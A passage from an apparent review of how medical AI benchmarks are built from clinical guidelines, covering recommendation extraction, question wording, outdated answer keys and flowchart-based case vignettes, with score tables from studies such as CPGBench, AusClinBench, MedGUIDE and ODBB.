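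Larger collections have to select documents automatically. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, built the benchmark CPGBench from guidelines in 24 specialties. They collected 6,115 documents, used GPT-4o to remove position papers and consensus statements, and kept the 3,418 guidelines published since 2015. They left out documents marked as archived but downloaded everything from websites that gave no status, so some superseded editions probably remain. In a benchmark for one disease, two editions of the same guideline could give different answer keys for the same question.

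### Extracting the recommendations

ESC guidelines give advice in paragraphs, tables, flowcharts and boxes. Masimov and colleagues extracted the paragraphs with software that can follow two-column pages. They entered the tables, figures and boxes by hand and compared each with the original PDF. This produced 627 structured records, each linked to its exact place in the guideline.

The records keep the class of a recommendation and its level of evidence in separate fields. In ESC guidelines, the class is the strength of the recommendation. Class I means that a treatment "is recommended", IIa that it "should be considered", IIb that it "may be considered", and III that doctors should not use it. The level, from A to C, grades the evidence. A recommendation can be class I and level C if experts agree on it but nobody has run a good trial, and a single "strength" field would hide this difference.

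A factual question needs only one recommendation, but a table may hold a dozen. For one version of their search index, Masimov and colleagues split most of their 158 tables into 547 recommendations and 82 single rows. They left the 71 figures whole, which makes sense for a flowchart because a box labeled "start anticoagulation" means little without the arrows leading to it. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) uses a similar procedure outside medicine, in fields such as education and dietetics. It discards paragraphs that call for no action and splits the rest into rules, each of which a person could break without breaking another.

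CPGBench automates the slow work of entering tables by hand. It gave GPT-4o the plain text of each guideline, with instructions to copy every recommendation word for word and record its strength, the patients it covers, the action and the goal. This yielded 32,155 recommendations. Clinicians and medical students checked 1,160 of them, from 106 documents, and judged about 97% at least partly correct. The strength field had the most errors, with 94.5% fully correct. This may be because guidelines often print the strength in a separate table column, and conversion to plain text can detach it from its recommendation.

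Some errors came from sentences that only sound like recommendations. One stated that all patients need long-term rehabilitation after a nerve transfer, but it came from the committee's comments in UK guidance. The check also covered only what GPT-4o had extracted, so it can't show how many recommendations the model missed. The model must have missed some, because the team cut off any text beyond its input limit.

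*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problems of working with PDFs by starting from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians available as structured files. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the clinical content, and a program checks for empty fields and duplicates. A model also compares each record with the source and flags any clinical logic the source doesn't contain.

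Models' mistakes show which fields an extraction has to preserve. In the ESC study, GPT-5.4 answered all 160 questions without seeing the guidelines, and a clinician confirmed 59 distinct errors among the statements that a checking model had flagged. Twenty-five were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold, and in six GPT-5.4 cited a part of the guideline for something it does not contain. The other 28 concerned the strength or direction of a recommendation (14), its class or level (8), or the patients it applies to (6). A reference answer that recorded only the recommended action could not expose these 28 errors, nearly half of the total.

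### Conditional advice flattened into a fact

Most recommendations apply only under certain conditions, which a short question can easily omit. In one example from CPGBench's extraction instructions, the source advises a follow-up CT scan after treatment for early pancreatic cancer only if the patient has unusual symptoms. The structured record puts the action, "Perform a CT scan of the chest, abdomen, and pelvis", in one field and the symptoms in another. A question writer who looked only at the action might ask which scan patients should have after treatment and mark CT as the correct answer, which contradicts the guidance for patients without unusual symptoms.

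The strength of a recommendation can also be lost. If a guideline says that doctors should consider a drug, the question "What is the recommended treatment?" turns an option into an instruction. A question about the RAS rule would be too broad if it asked about "patients with colorectal cancer" without the word "metastatic", since most patients with early disease will never be candidates for cetuximab.

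One remedy is to ask the same question about two patients to whom different rules apply. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) has 142 questions on rules that Australian clinicians must follow, from vaccination schedules to drug subsidies. Four of them ask about two patients, one of whom is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, because some Australian rules differ for these patients. Epstein tested 28 models between July and October 2026. In 13 of the 112 answers to these four questions, the model got the Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander patient's half wrong, and six of the 13 gave the value for the general population. Most of those answers would have counted as correct if the question had described only the other patient.

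Models also overlook conditions even when the text is in the prompt. One AusClinBench item depends on a clause that allows an exception in "exceptional circumstances". Eleven of the 28 models answered it correctly from memory, and only 15 did so with the clause in the prompt. The other 13 said that no exception applied.

### Wording the question

A question that begins "According to the 2025 ESC guideline on valvular heart disease" indicates which document the model should recall. Doctors rarely give that hint when they ask about a patient, and Bergamaschi and colleagues automatically remove mentions of guidelines from their questions. If the answer depends on the country or the edition, however, a model that isn't given the guideline's name can give an answer that is correct only under a different guideline or edition. Epstein therefore instructs every model in the prompt to answer by the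 Australian rules. In NPCBench, Wang and colleagues name the edition only in the six of 350 vignette and planning questions whose answers depend on it. They keep the references that support the answers in a separate record.

Wrong options need as much care as the correct answer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues write them from common misconceptions, outdated recommendations, and advice meant for other patients. A model's wrong answer is then somewhat informative, since choosing an outdated recommendation suggests that the model learned an earlier edition of the guideline. Epstein took some of his wrong options from answers that models gave when the questions were asked without options. These options are plausible because models have already given them as answers, but they might be harder for the models that supplied them. The questions were about as difficult for three models tested later, which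 had supplied no options, as for the other models, but there were too few answers to detect a modest effect.

Question writers also tend to reveal the correct option by making it longer and more carefully qualified than the rest, because they want it to be indisputable. Epstein usually wrote the correct option first, so he lists the options in alphabetical order to keep the position from revealing the answer.

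### How much the options help

Wang and colleagues used 71 guideline questions from the first level of NPCBench to measure how much even well-written answer options help a model. Physicians had confirmed that a short-answer version of each question tested the same knowledge.

| Model | Correct with options | Correct without options | Drop in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67 of 71 | 62 of 71 | 7.0 (0.0 to 14.1) |
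| GPT-4.1 | 61 of 71 | 52 of 71 | 12.7 (2.8 to 22.5) |
| GPT-5.1 | 65 of 71 | 54 of 71 | 15.5 (5.6 to 25.4) |

These drops are much smaller than the 31-point average that Nananukul and Kejriwal found on general exams, probably because the physicians chose questions that have a definite answer even without the options. The study appeared in late 2026, and newer models may lose fewer points.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the whole difference. GPT-5.1 failed 17 questions without options, and random guessing among four options would have gotten about four of them right, but its score with options was 11 questions higher. Providing options also narrowed Gemini 3.1's lead over GPT-5.1 from eight questions to two, though 71 questions are too few to measure that gap precisely.

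With free-text questions, a scorer may reject a correct answer for its wording. Epstein scores by exact match, and an early version of AusClinBench marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key was "entire_limb". He gave nine such items a list of options and ran all the models again. The number of cases in which a model failed one of these items both from memory and with the rule supplied fell from 107 to 16. Ignoring capitals, dashes and articles would have resolved only 25 of the 107. On another converted item, the number of models answering correctly from memory rose from 0 to 27 of 28. Epstein's data can't show whether the models already knew the answer but phrased it differently, or whether the list made the question easy.

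### Questions that the guideline leaves open

Guidelines sometimes make no recommendation because the evidence is too weak. A question writer looking for clear answers will skip those passages, so the benchmark won't test whether a model invents a recommendation. AusClinBench includes five items, all on immunisation, for which the correct response is that the guideline gives no directive. The 28 models gave a directive in 115 of 140 answers (82%).

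A model that never committed to an answer would score perfectly on these five items. Epstein therefore pairs each with a question on the same topic that the guideline does settle, and gives credit only if the model withholds a directive on the first and commits to an answer on the second. The models did this for 23 of 140 pairs (16%). With five pairs per model, the result gives some evidence about the 28 models as a group but almost none about which is best.

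### Checking the key

Automatic checks catch only some of the faults in the questions. Masimov and colleagues drafted theirs with Qwen3-Max, which is from a different family than the GPT models they were testing, to make it less likely that the drafting and tested models would share mistakes. Software then rejected near-duplicates and checked that each question was answerable, contained no phrase that gave the answer away and quoted numbers correctly. An internist with more than ten years of experience reviewed the remaining questions. She approved 20 of the first 32, and by the end she had corrected 40 of the 160, or one in four. Because she was the only reviewer, it is unknown how many a second reviewer would have changed.

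Reviewers checked NPCBench for missing facts, leading wording and inconsistent guideline editions. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the answer keys for AusClinBench himself, and the benchmark has had no independent review so far. Agreement among models cannot replace a reviewer. On one of Epstein's billing questions, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that the official source contradicts, but on a question about rheumatic fever, 19 of 28 models correctly disagreed with the key.

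### When the guideline changes

The rheumatic fever question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive antibiotics after one episode that left the heart unharmed. Epstein took the answer key from a 2017 review article, which gave ten years or until the age of 21. The Australian guideline had changed in 2020 to at least five years after the last episode or until 21, whichever is longer. Eight models earned the point by giving the 2017 rule, while the 19 that gave the current rule did not.

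An outdated key therefore biases comparisons between models, because it marks current answers wrong and outdated answers right. A single wrong key can shift the difference between a model with current knowledge and one with old knowledge by two questions, which is as large as Gemini 3.1's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 250 guideline questions in NPCBench. In a multiple-choice test, the current answer may be missing or listed as a wrong option. The RAS rule could have produced such an item, because the key "no patient with a KRAS mutation should receive cetuximab" became wrong when guidelines accepted the drug as part of a combination for KRAS G12C.

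AusClinBench has a system for catching outdated keys. Each item records the web address of its source, the date the author consulted it, the exact sentence that supports the key and the date from which the rule applied. A program revisits the source and checks that the sentence is still there. It missed the rheumatic fever error, presumably because the sentence is still in the 2017 article. The program can detect changes to a page, but it can't detect that a newer document has replaced the page. For that, the record would have to point to the issuing body's current edition. Epstein had stored every model's reply, so he could correct the key and rescore the answers from memory without running the models again. The correction moved scores by 0.7 points.

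Many of the models' own errors also come from superseded rules. Epstein tested ten models in July 2026 and classified 153 of their wrong answers, but could not classify another 418. Of the 153, 66% gave an earlier Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule and 12% gave a value he could not find in any rule. On one recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models answered wrongly from memory, 25 of them with the previous rule, and all 28 answered correctly when given the new text. Masimov and colleagues counted such answers separately from other errors and found that 37 of the 606 statements flagged by their checking model followed a different edition of the guideline.

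A question drawn from a new guideline doesn't necessarily test recent knowledge. Tan and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which GPT-4o, released in May 2024, appeared to follow guidelines published after its release. In some cases, the new edition repeated an old recommendation, such as yearly influenza vaccination for nearly everyone over six months old. To test whether a model is current, a benchmark needs recommendations that have changed. Bergamaschi and colleagues found them by comparing the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, and wrote 630 scenarios on 140 updated topics. Web search raised the share of fully acceptable answers from Gemini models on these scenarios by 4.6 percentage points, but the models still scored far lower than they did with the updated guidance in the prompt.

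### Recognising, naming and following a recommendation

CPGBench tries to test three kinds of knowledge separately, whereas a factual question tests one. For each of its 32,155 recommendations, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives that advice to a patient. In the first test, the model under evaluation reads the whole conversation and identifies any clinical recommendation in it. In the second, it gives the title of the guideline that the recommendation comes from. For the third, Tan and colleagues cut the conversation just before the doctor gives the advice, and the model writes the next reply. GPT-4o judges the answers.

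The scores, published in 2026, are for models released between April 2024 and August 2025:

| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
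| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between the first and last columns as a gap between knowing a guideline and applying it. But the first test is a poor measure of knowledge, because the recommendation is in the conversation and a careful reader with no medical training could often find it. That would explain why Llama 3 8B, a small model, matches GPT-5 on this test but scores 41 points lower on the third. DeepSeek-R1, which was best at recognising recommendations, had also generated the conversations. The second test does require recall, and the low scores suggest that a model can learn a rule without learning which document states it.

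GPT-4o, the judge, also widens the gap by grading the recognition test more leniently. Clinicians and medical students graded a sample of 600 answers for each test, and gave half marks to about 41% of answers in the recognition test and 44% in the third test. GPT-4o could give only full marks or none. It accepted about 80% of the half-right answers in the recognition test but 43% in the third. If it had accepted 43% in both, recognition scores would have been roughly 15 points lower on that sample, which is a large part of the average gap of 37 points. The third test is also harsh because a reply that sensibly begins with a question to the patient fails if it leaves out the one recommendation being checked.

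AusClinBench allows a cleaner comparison because every model answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with the relevant clause in the prompt. From memory, scores ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick in July 2026 to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro that September. Models gave a wrong answer in at least one of the two versions in 791 cases. In 684 of these (86%), the model was wrong from memory and right with the clause. Some clauses state the answer outright, so the second version of those questions tests little more than reading, but the share was still 81% when they were excluded. Epstein chose rules that are precise and easy to check, so once a model has the text, applying it seldom takes much clinical judgement.

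## How are guideline decision paths turned into case vignettes?

A factual question usually covers one recommendation, but guidelines often join recommendations into flowcharts, where the right treatment depends on a series of earlier answers. A decision path is one route through such a chart, from the first branch to a recommended step. It outlines a patient's diagnosis, test results and treatment so far. To make a vignette for the middle tier, a designer writes a case that meets every condition on the path but stops before the final step, then asks what should happen next.

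### From flowchart to question

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MedGUIDE*, automated this for 17 common cancers. They started from 55 NCCN flowcharts and left out any with loops or ambiguous end points. A language model read a picture of each chart and converted it into a tree in which each branch ends in a recommended step. GPT-4o then listed every path through the tree from start to end, and the team checked the paths by hand.

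One path comes from the chart for acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that doctors treat with arsenic trioxide and a drug related to vitamin A. The patient relapses for the first time less than six months after finishing both drugs. Further treatment brings a second remission, and he is not a candidate for a transplant. The path ends with consolidation with arsenic trioxide, meaning more courses of the drug to keep the leukaemia from coming back.

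Fourteen language models, from GPT-4.1 to the very small Llama 3.2 1B, wrote patient cases to fit the paths. The answer options for each case are all the leaves of the same tree, so each wrong option is a real recommendation for some other patient with the same disease. The number of options varies from tree to tree, so Li and colleagues also report a score that gives more weight to questions with more options. This score is about two points lower for most models.

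The team then filtered the 16,000 questions. Six annotators graded 500 of them from 1 to 5 on five clinical criteria, such as whether the patient is plausible and whether the reference answer follows the guideline. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate those grades and used it to grade the other 15,500. Four more language models graded clarity, consistency and other general qualities. The team kept a question if all ten grades were above 2 and their average was above 3, which left 7,747 questions, or 48%.

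This filter is weaker than it sounds. The paper calls the annotators medical experts, but its appendix lists one third-year medical student and five people from fields such as stem cell biology and epidemiology. A question can also pass with a reference answer graded 3, which means "acceptable but not ideal".

The filter also let through questions that give away the answer, although the writing models were instructed not to reveal it. The paper's example leukaemia vignette mentions a plan to start six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation, then asks for the next step in consolidation. The other printed example, about a boy with a bone cancer called Ewing sarcoma, asks whether to consider whole lung irradiation, and the reference answer is to consider it. Two examples are too few to show how common the fault is, but they are probably not the worst questions in the set, since authors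 choose which examples to print.

### Scores with and without the flowchart

Li and colleagues tested 25 models, most of them twice. The second time, the prompt included the decision tree for the case. These are some of the results, published in 2025:

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with the tree in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 77.5% |
| o4-mini | 60.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 60.1% |
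| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.5% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 67.1% |
| Meditron-70B | 25.3% | 49.0% |

GPT-4.1 scored highest from memory. The specialised medical models did badly, probably because most were built on older general models. The 25 models ranked in much the same order on the vignettes as on a general medical exam (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order).

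The errors in the second column are harder to explain. With the tree in the prompt, a model only has to match the patient to the branches, but even o4-mini got 22% of the questions wrong. Either the models follow flowcharts poorly, or some vignettes do not lead to exactly one leaf.

### Handing the flowchart to a program

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (October 2026), Lu, Guo and colleagues compared their system, MedDEx, with methods that leave the whole decision to a language model, giving every method the same guideline. In MedDEx, the model reads the case and fills in a value for each condition in the guideline, such as "transplant candidate: no". A program then uses those values to follow the guideline's branches, and the model writes the answer from the remaining options.

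The team used MedGUIDE, the newer MEGA-CDP, and LungCURE, whose cases come from patient records. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced MEGA-CDP, which also generates cases from guideline paths but requires models to give the path as well as the conclusion. Its test set has 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines. In the paper's own tests of 16 models, reaching the right conclusion and following the right path were partly separate abilities.

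| Method | MedGUIDE, Qwen3-8B | MedGUIDE, Llama-3.1-8B | MEGA-CDP conclusion, Qwen3-8B | MEGA-CDP conclusion, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 68.8% | 66.7% | 83.2% | 74.3% |
| MedAgents, a team of model "specialists" | 69.4% | 56.1% | 77.2% | 67.3% |
| MA-RAG, repeated retrieval | 69.3% | 68.9% | 83.7% | 75.0% |
| MedDEx, program follows the tree | 69.7% | 69.3% | 96.3% | 92.2% |

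On MEGA-CDP, the program raised agreement with the reference conclusion by 13 points for one model and 18 for the other. On MedGUIDE, it added less than one point for Qwen and less than three for Llama. Lu and colleagues explain that several options may remain on MedGUIDE after the program has run. If so, part of the missing 30% comes from vignettes that fit more than one leaf, and more careful reasoning would not recover it. The size of that part is unclear, because the two benchmarks are scored differently and larger models reach 78% on MedGUIDE.

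The MEGA-CDP result also needs a caveat because the benchmark's cases come from its decision trees and the program is a translation of the same trees, so it nearly retraces the steps that produced the answer key. Its 96% shows that a small model makes mistakes when it has to follow a flowchart by itself, but not that fixed rules would choose better treatment for patients. Path similarity also rose only modestly, from 77.6% to 80.7% for Qwen.

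Having several copies of a model discuss the case did not fix the mistakes. With Qwen, MedAgents scored 0.6 points higher on MedGUIDE than the model alone, but it made about 21 model calls and took 152 seconds per question, compared with one call and 0.9 seconds. The study covers only small models, and a frontier model might make far fewer errors on its own.

### Six kinds of decision

In MedGUIDE, the task for every patient is to choose which leaf comes next. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, instead built the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark (ODBB) around the different decisions a guideline requires. It has a guideline track of 1,586 items from 69 NCCN guidelines, as they stood in March 2026, and a second track from published case reports. For the guideline track, a language model reads the guideline pages and drafts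 pieces of the decision graph. A program then joins the pieces and produces the items. The shape of the graph and the facts missing from the case determine the type of each item.

| Question type | Items | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel options | 920 | Deal with a point where the guideline allows several treatments | Two chemotherapy regimens, FOLFOX and CAPOX, after surgery for stage III colon cancer |
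| Missing information | 348 | Notice that a necessary fact is absent and ask for it | Metastatic colorectal cancer with no RAS or BRAF result |
| Handoff within a guideline | 136 | Send the patient to another part of the same guideline | Breast cancer that has spread to the brain |
| Upstream routing | 110 | Choose the right pathway before deciding anything within it | Liver cancer that could go to surgery, transplant or drug treatment |
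| Evidence resolution | 69 | Name the evidence that would decide between pathways | Melanoma in a lymph node, with observation or immunotherapy possible |
| Single path | 3 | Take the only step the guideline supports | None given |

The missing-information example is almost the same as the RAS vignette.

Zhang and colleagues ran nine models in May 2026 and scored the answers with a program. The table shows the percentage that were fully correct, leaving out the three single-path items:

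| Model | All guideline items | Parallel options | Missing information | Handoff | Upstream routing | Evidence resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2 | 49.7 | 24.1 | 13.2 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.5 | 47.8 | 16.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5 | 32.2 | 45.9 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | 31.8 | 45.9 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 31.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 31.5 | 43.6 | 18.1 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 44.8 |
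| GPT-5.5 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 12.9 | 14.0 | 19.1 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 40.7 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0 | 32.2 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 15.8 | 21.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 14.5 |

These scores are very low for models that do well on medical exams. No model answered more than a fifth of the handoff or routing items correctly, and all nine failed the same 567 of the 1,586 items (36%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models share a limitation, mainly that they cannot judge which pathway applies before reasoning within it.

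### Do the models share a limit?

Their own counts do not support the second half of that claim. Handoff and routing items make up 176 of the 567 unsolved items, or 31%. Nearly all the rest are parallel-option and missing-information items.

Some items will defeat all nine models even if the models have nothing in common, simply because each one fails often. If their errors were independent, the expected share of unsolved items would be the product of the nine failure rates. The following table compares that figure with the actual share:

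| Question type | Unsolved if errors were independent | Unsolved by all nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel options | 1% | 22% |
| Missing information | 23% | 47% |
| Evidence resolution | 4% | 35% |
| Handoff | 63% | 77% |
| Upstream routing | 47% | 65% |

Low individual scores would leave 63% of the handoff items unsolved even if the models had no shared weakness. The clearest sign of shared failure is in the parallel-option items, where all nine models missed 200 of the same items, when only about eight would be expected without a shared weakness. Many models therefore have a weakness in common, but it is mostly in choices within a pathway.

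The cause could be the models or the items. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 84% of the guideline items (1,337) require the model to ask for more information before acting. That count combines the parallel-option, missing-information and evidence items. The paper describes parallel-option items as a choice between treatments, but the expected answer to most of them is apparently to ask for the fact that would settle the choice. A model that picks a reasonable regimen, as an oncologist might, would then be marked wrong.

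The handoff and routing items instead reward acting or routing the patient. Seven of the nine models did this in only 5% to 9% of items, while the answer key calls for it in about 16%. If those rates refer to the guideline track, the model with the highest rate among the seven did so about 143 times, so it would have failed at least 103 of the 246 handoff and routing items by asking for more information. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted or routed the patient far more often (27% and 33%) and came first and third on both item types. A general tendency to ask for more information therefore explains some of what looks like poor navigation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception, because it was cautious overall but still came second on both.

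The same imbalance affects the safety result. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 acted too early in about 21% of items, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. The correct answer to five out of six items is "ask first", so a model that acts too early has many more chances to fail than an overcautious one. The share of cases with a missing fact depends on how the benchmark's designers generated them, and it may be very different in clinics.

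Some items may also lack a clear answer. On nine items, none of the nine models earned even partial credit, and the paper labels six of those items "ambiguous routing target". A later audit found few plainly wrong reference answers, but a reference answer can be correct and still be only one of several that a specialist would accept.

No clinicians took the test, so the main claim remains unproven. If oncologists could solve most of the 567 items from the same text, the items would show a real limit of these models, but if oncologists also failed, the items or the scoring would more likely be at fault. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2026, so the test could show such a limit only for models of that generation.

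### Changing one fact

Paired vignettes test whether a model uses the fact that should decide its answer. They present the same patient twice, with that fact changed so that the correct answer changes too. A correct answer to a single vignette doesn't show that the model used the fact, because a model that recommends chemotherapy for every patient with a certain cancer will be right whenever chemotherapy is right. On paired vignettes, that model may get half of the answers right, but it will never get both answers in a pair right.

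*Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included six such pairs among its 48 vignettes. These patients' cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Surgeons can sometimes remove all the visible deposits, but the operation is long and helps only selected patients. The pairs varied the patient's general fitness, whether surgeons expected to remove all the tumour, whether the disease had progressed during first treatment, the number of liver metastases, the cell type, and the side of the bowel where the cancer began. The team based the reference answers on a 2026 consensus guideline. Two colorectal surgeons reviewed them independently and agreed on about 95% of the classifications.

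Ten models answered every vignette three times on 8 and 9 September 2026. On the 36 unpaired vignettes, 56% of answers fully matched the reference. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 63%, and Hy4-preview lowest, at 49%, but chance could explain the differences between models. Ten of these vignettes were also used to develop the prompt, and without them the overall figure fell to 50%.

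A model passed a pair if its answer changed in the right direction in at least two of three runs.

| Pairs passed, out of six | Models |
|---|---|
| 3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.5 Pro |
| 1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Hy4-preview |
| 0 | GLM-5.3-Flash, Grok 4.5 |

That makes 15 passes in 60 attempts. Six pairs are far too few to rank the models, since a score of three out of six has a 95% interval of 19% to 81%. But as a group, the models often failed to account for the fact that should have changed the treatment. The team turned off extended reasoning where it could and set it to the minimum elsewhere, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

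Some vignettes also asked for a risk category, which helps show whether a model fails at assessing risk or at choosing treatment. GLM-5.3-Flash classified the risk correctly in 89% of its answers but chose a suitable treatment for high-risk patients in only 12.5%. For Kimi K3, the figures were 93% and 33%. Only nine scenarios tested risk classification and eight tested treatment, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model can recognise a warning sign and then recommend treatment as if it were absent.

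### Leaving a fact out

A designer can also remove the decisive fact. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) does this with South Korea's rules on which cancer drugs the national insurer pays for. Each rule is a list of conditions, and each condition is met, not met, or impossible to judge because information is missing. A patient is eligible only if all the conditions are met, and ineligible if any is not met. If none has failed but at least one cannot be judged, the case is undeterminable.

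For example, the insurer covers topotecan, given alone, as a second treatment for recurrent cervical cancer. A patient with recurrent disease is eligible if she is on her second treatment and ineligible if she is on her first. If the case doesn't specify which treatment she is on, her eligibility can't be determined. The team wrote one case of each kind for 74 drug regimens in cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer, which makes 222 cases. They presented the patients as lists of attributes rather than as stories, and gave the models the official guideline.

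The study appeared in June 2026. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% for GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six models recognised at least 93% of the eligible cases and 86% of the ineligible ones, but did much worse on the 74 undeterminable cases:

| Model | Recognised as undeterminable | Called eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 44.6% |
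| GPT-5 Mini | 55.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6% | 50.0% |

In 196 of the 235 errors, the model gave a definite verdict when a fact was missing, nearly always in the patient's favour. Some of these errors arose because the document mentions one condition, that the hospital must be on an approved list, only in a footnote. Most models overlooked it, so they couldn't recognise that the fact needed to check it was missing. This probably contributed to the worst result, in uterine cancer, where the models recognised only 17% of undeterminable cases. Instructing the models to check every condition in turn made no significant difference.

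These results seem to contradict ODBB, where most models asked for information too often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely of the nine models to commit to an answer there, yet here it was the best at withholding a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on ODBB's missing-information items but missed almost half of the undeterminable cases here. Caution evidently depends a good deal on the prompt and answer format, so one benchmark isn't enough to establish whether a model is cautious.

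The right answer to a missing-information item also depends on whose rules apply. When a record does not mention earlier chemotherapy, a doctor may reasonably assume there was none, whereas an insurance reviewer treats the omission as missing evidence. Seo and colleagues chose the reviewer's rule and warn that their findings apply to administrative decisions. Designers of a clinical benchmark need to specify which omissions count as missing information. The RAS vignette is a clear case because no oncologist would assume that an unreported result was normal.

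### Echoes, tidy cases and machine authors

Vignettes built from a guideline path tend to repeat the guideline's wording. MedGUIDE's prompt required the patient's details to match each node of the path precisely, and phrases such as "second morphologic remission" and "not a transplant candidate" appear unchanged from the guideline chart in the leukaemia case. A model can then find the right branch by matching words, especially when the tree is in the prompt. In a clinic, a clinician first has to decide that a 74-year-old with heart failure is not a transplant candidate. Benchmark designers can restore that step by giving the patient's age and heart function instead of the conclusion. They can also ask the same question in both forms to measure how much the repeated wording affects the results.

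A case that contains only relevant facts helps the model in a different way, because every detail is a hint. Qi and colleagues deliberately included a clinical attribute only if it mattered to the decision. None of their 36 unpaired vignettes gives the patient's age, sex or tumour gene results. Omitting irrelevant details makes it easier to identify which fact a model failed to use, but real patients have dozens of findings and no indication of which ones matter. It is uncertain how much the omission helps models, since the GAPS test of irrelevant details found almost no effect and the study of hindsight found a large one.

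When a language model writes the cases, they include its habits and mistakes. Eleven of the fourteen models that wrote MedGUIDE's vignettes were also among the 25 that took the test, and some may interpret text in their own style more easily. The weakest model that wrote vignettes, Llama 3.2 1B, answered only 31% of the finished questions correctly. Li and colleagues used many models to vary the language, which also keeps any one model's style from dominating. A case can still read well but be clinically wrong, and a filter trained on the grades of one medical student and five non-clinicians may not catch it.

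### Vignettes adapted from patients

Starting from real patients avoids some of these problems. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in non-metastatic melanoma care*, adapted 59 vignettes from the records of people treated at their hospital in Shaoxing, China. They kept the facts that determine treatment, such as the thickness of the melanoma, whether its surface had broken down, the state of the lymph nodes and the severity of other illnesses. They changed patients' jobs, timelines and other identifying details. Each model had to stage the tumour, choose a treatment and specify how to carry it out, including how much skin to remove around the melanoma.

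The team tested seven models between 15 March and 1 April 2026. Five cancer specialists, who did not know which model had written which answer, gave marks from 1 to 6. These are the averages:

| Model | Stage | Choice of treatment | Details of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.56 | 5.63 | 4.94 |
| Gemini-3.1 | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.17 |
| GLM-5 | 4.74 | 5.53 | 4.47 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4.60 | 5.48 | 4.38 |
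| Baichuan-M3-Plus | 4.33 | 5.18 | 3.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.30 | 5.13 | 4.21 |
| AntAngelMed | 2.93 | 5.12 | 3.47 |

The models' scores differ little on the choice of treatment and more on the stage and the details. AntAngelMed, a medical model, often got the stage wrong but still received over 5 for its treatments. Either the broad choice seldom depends on the exact stage, as with the care decisions in NPCBench, or the specialists marked it leniently. Checking the details revealed errors that a multiple-choice question about the next step would have missed, such as AntAngelMed's tendency to recommend removing too little skin.

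Wu and colleagues report that performance falls in stage III, when the melanoma has reached the lymph nodes or nearby skin, but the drop is not consistent across models and substages. No model averaged above 4.62 for staging IIIB tumours, but GPT-5.2 received full marks for IIIC and IIID and only 4.5 for IA, the earliest stage. With nine stages and 59 cases, each average comes from six or seven patients. The published intervals are also too narrow, because they appear to have been calculated as if the five marks for each answer were independent. Counting patients instead would make them about twice as wide.

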